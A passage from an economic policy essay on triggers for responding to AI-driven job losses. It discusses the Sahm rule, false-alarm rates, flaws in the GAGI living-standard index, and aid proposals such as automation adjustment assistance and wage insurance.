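Ordinary unemployment insurance needs no warning, because workers can claim it as soon as they are laid off. Extending it takes longer. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber) explains that federal law adds 13 or 20 weeks of benefits in states where unemployment passes certain thresholds. The national rate did not reach one of these thresholds, 6.5 percent, until October 2008, ten months into the recession. Congress has therefore passed temporary extensions in every recession of the past 40 years. During the pandemic, many states took months to put them into effect, according to the economic policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026.

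In 2008, cash payments took about three months to start reaching households. The economist Claudia Sahm recounts in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* that the payments became law on 13 February and arrived between May and July. The tax agency needed 60 days just to program its systems. Without preparation, it could not have sent payments between late January and mid-May, when it is busy with tax returns.

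Retraining takes longer still. The main US model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for up to three years of training for people who lost jobs because of foreign trade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) notes that the program is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022, so Congress would have to revive it first.

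The best available guide to limits on deployment is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill mainly covers dangerous models, so a law to slow the replacement of workers might take more or less time.

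The table applies these times to the clerk. It assumes that the government has already agreed on its response.

| Response | Harm it could still prevent | Time to take effect | Warning needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment benefits | Much of the first fall in spending | Already running | None needed |
| Longer benefits | The second fall, in late July 2027 | About 3 months (assumed) | Late April 2027 |
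| Cash payment | The second fall, in late July 2027 | 3 months, as in 2008 | Late April 2027 |
| Retraining | Having no new occupation when benefits end | Up to 3 years | July 2024 for the longest courses |
| Limits on deployment | The job loss itself | 18 months, as in the draft bill | July 2025 |

No living-standard measure could give the last two warnings, because the clerk's living standard would not yet have changed. But if AI displaced clerks over several years, data on the first to lose work could still come early enough to help those who would lose it later.

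### The Sahm rule

Fixing a trigger in advance removes the time spent deciding whether to act. The best-known example is the Sahm rule, which Sahm proposed in 2019 to start cash payments automatically in a recession. It is relevant to AI because research suggests that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession (AI Frontiers, *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, 2026).

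The rule takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average from the previous 12 months:

(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) / 3 − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.50

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the latest three monthly rates, in percent. Averaging them reduces the monthly noise. Because the rule is based on a rise in unemployment, it can trigger an alarm while unemployment is still low. It would have done so in April 2008, six months before the national rate reached 6.5 percent.

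Sahm proposed a first round of payments totaling 0.7 percent of GDP. Every adult would get the same amount, and parents would get an additional half of that amount for each child. If unemployment rose by at least two percentage points, a second round would follow a year later.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). It also gave a signal twice shortly before a recession began, and once, in November 1976, when there was no recession. The Service points out that this is a pattern in a small sample and that no theory implies it must continue.

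In July 2024 the rule fired again, at 0.53. Sahm had already told Fortune (2024) that immigration and changes in the supply of workers since the pandemic probably made the job market look weaker than it was. On the day the rule fired, she said she was not worried that the economy was then in recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The job market had cooled, and almost two-thirds of the previous year's rise in unemployment came from people who had lost jobs, but employment and output were still growing. By February 2025 no recession had followed, and the indicator was down to 0.27, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

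If Sahm's payments had been law, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion. Reason, a libertarian magazine, said it was good that they weren't, because the government already owed $35 trillion. Some of the money would have helped people who were struggling anyway, but most of it would have gone to people who had lost nothing.

The rule can also miss real harm. In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so if AI discouraged graduates from looking, the rule might never fire. One month of job losses proves little, though. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which was enough to keep unemployment steady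 when net immigration was near zero.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that state versions of the rule often gave false alarms, after which unemployment stayed flat or fell, partly because early estimates for a single state are so noisy. The national version gave few false alarms. State triggers are therefore less useful than they might seem for detecting harm if AI affects some places first. A separate trigger for each occupation would probably have the same problem, because most surveys include so few people in any one job.

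### How often an alarm would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate indicator can often raise false alarms. Suppose one raises an alarm in 80 percent of the months when AI is doing serious harm, and in 5 percent of the months when it isn't. If months are independent, a year without serious harm has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²).

How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common harm is. If harm occurs in 2 percent of months, 1,000 months include 20 with harm and 980 without. The indicator fires in 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, or about 25 percent, are correct.

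Acting on every alarm would therefore mean 49 needless responses for every 16 useful ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harm is at least 49/16 times (about three times) as bad as responding needlessly. A miss counts only for the damage that a response would have prevented, so even a correct alarm is worth little if the response is a retraining course that comes too late.

A second measure can make a large difference. The table assumes that the second measure is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent.

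| When the government acts | Harmful months caught, out of 20 | False alarms in 980 harmless months | Chance that an alarm is right | Harmless years with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When one chosen measure fires | 16 | 49 | 25% | 46% |
| When both fire | About 13 | About 2 | 84% | 3% |
| When either fires | About 19 | About 96 | 17% | 71% |

Requiring both measures to signal harm before acting removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about three more of the 20 harmful months. If only the first measure signals harm, the chance that the harm is real drops from 25 percent to about 6 percent. Acting would then be justified only if missing real harm were about 15 times as bad as responding needlessly. That might be true of a cheap response, such as interviewing a few hundred clerks, but probably not of sending money to every adult.

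The second measure helps much less if the same errors affect both. If half of one measure's false alarms coincided with the other's, only about 34 percent of joint alarms would be correct. One unusual sample in the Current Population Survey, for example, could distort both the unemployment rate and the fast poverty estimates. Payroll records and a household survey of rent arrears would be a better pair, because one comes from employers and the other from families. But the survey might need three months of answers, which would use up much of the time before the clerk's benefits ran out.

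Months are not really independent either. A false alarm often lasts several months, as in 2024, so there would be fewer separate false alarms than calculated, but each would last longer. The 80 and 5 percent figures are also assumptions. Sahm could test her rule on decades of recessions, but there is no record of past AI shocks on which to test a trigger.

A government could match its response to the strength of the evidence. If one measure triggered an alarm, the tax agency could prepare its payment systems and a survey agency could interview more people in exposed jobs. The government would send payments only after the second measure also triggered an alarm. Sahm suggests a similar compromise, in which Congress sets the size and form of the payments in advance but still votes, after the alarm, on whether to send them.

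### Why inflation alone can lower the GAGI index

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a trigger based on living standards instead of jobs. The Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index is meant to show regulators each year whether ordinary people are sharing in growth. It uses the Gini coefficient, G, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). For each country and year, the calculation is:

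(1 − G) × GDP per person ÷ consumer price index

The index is the result divided by its 2010 value, so a figure below 1 is supposed to mean that people are worse off than in 2010.

However, the GDP figures are in constant 2015 dollars, so they are already adjusted for inflation, and dividing by consumer prices adjusts them again. Suppose that all prices and incomes rise by 20 percent, while GDP per person stays at $50,000 in constant dollars and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.4. People can buy exactly what they could before, but the index falls by 17 percent, from 0.6 × $50,000 ÷ 1.0 = $30,000 to 0.6 × $50,000 ÷ 1.2 = $25,000.

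Kandasamy anticipates the objection and replies that the two adjustments use different baskets of goods. The GDP adjustment covers what a country produces, including exports and machinery, while the consumer index covers what households buy, including imports. From 2021 to 2023, consumer energy and import prices rose much faster than the prices of domestic output, and households did lose buying power.

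That loss is real, but the formula doesn't isolate it. If consumer prices rose by 20 percent and output prices by 18 percent, the gap between them would reduce buying power by about 1.7 percent, but the index would fall by 17 percent. Dividing GDP in current dollars by consumer prices would solve the problem. Kandasamy suggests this check but has not run it, and expects the gap between the two price indexes to matter less than inequality.

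The double adjustment has a large effect in the paper's own figures. US consumer prices rose 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which alone would lower the index by about 20 percent. The rise in the US Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 would lower it by only 3 percent. Kandasamy's main finding is that the index has lagged behind GDP per person in every G7 country, and more so since 2022. Inflation could produce much of that pattern even if inequality had not changed.

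Kandasamy illustrates the trigger with a threshold of 0.85 but says each government should choose its own. The 20 percent inflation in the example would take the index from 1 to below 0.85 even if there were no harm. A corrected index could still help check who benefits from growth, but it would come too late for an early warning because it is annual and inequality figures often lag further behind.

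### Proposals that tie aid to labour data

Most other proposals use labour-market data. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a plan by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on the trade programme. It might start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with how quickly AI displaces workers. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed similar "AI insurance" for people who lose their jobs to AI.

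Anthropic's 2026 framework instead ties responses mainly to the overall unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would set up investment accounts for workers and insure them against pay cuts. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and support people whose benefits had run out and graduates who couldn't find a first job. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider more radical steps such as a universal basic income. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, because jobs can get worse without disappearing.

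Anthropic says it would support rules to slow displacement once unemployment reaches 10 percent. As an AI developer, it has a financial interest in where that threshold is set. If unemployment is now 4 percent, roughly 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work before the company backed the rules. If the rules then took 18 months to start, they would come too late for most of those people. Anthropic wants the investment accounts, however, to begin before any disruption is visible, because they grow slowly.

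Dynan and colleagues suggest setting some triggers in law. A new version of the trade programme could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could begin buying company shares if capital's share of national income rose too high. They argue that waiting for clear evidence is risky, citing the late response to Chinese imports. But capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did before ChatGPT. The cause matters little if the aim is to spread the gains from capital more widely.

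Automatic aid need not cost much more than the present system. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated unemployment benefit extensions from 2001 to 2015 and found that some automatic rules would have cost about as much as the extensions Congress improvised. Congress did slightly better at giving extra weeks when jobs were scarce, but it let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012.

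### Insurance that doesn't ask about AI

Some economists think aid should not depend on whether AI caused a job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends improving unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state, rather than creating Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders. Nobody knows which workers AI will hurt most. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but their jobs are now more popular than ever, so a special fund for them would have been wasted.

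It would also be hard to decide who qualified for aid specific to AI. If an insurer used AI to win customers from a rival, and the rival laid off clerks, those clerks would have lost work because of AI but would struggle to prove it. Employers' explanations are not reliable either. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 announced US job cuts in 2025, according to figures Kandasamy cites, but Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that critics suspect some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs actually caused by overhiring.

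General insurance avoids these disputes, but the present system leaves out many of the people AI seems most likely to harm. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim, and neither can most self-employed illustrators. A clerk who takes a lower-paid job gets no further help. Wage insurance could help in that last case. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. An eligible clerk whose pay fell from $4,000 to $3,000 a month would get $500 a month. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that this wage insurance substantially increased employment in the short run.

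They also suggest a middle course, in which people could qualify for aid because of a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large fall in earnings. Payroll and tax records can show all of these. An early-warning system for this kind of aid would only have to identify who was losing work or income, which is much easier than proving that AI was responsible.

Limits on deployment, unlike insurance, need evidence that AI caused the harm. If the clerks had lost their jobs because of high interest rates, slowing AI would not bring the jobs back, and everyone would lose whatever benefits the technology would have brought. Cochrane's objection to steering AI without understanding it is therefore stronger against these limits than against insurance.
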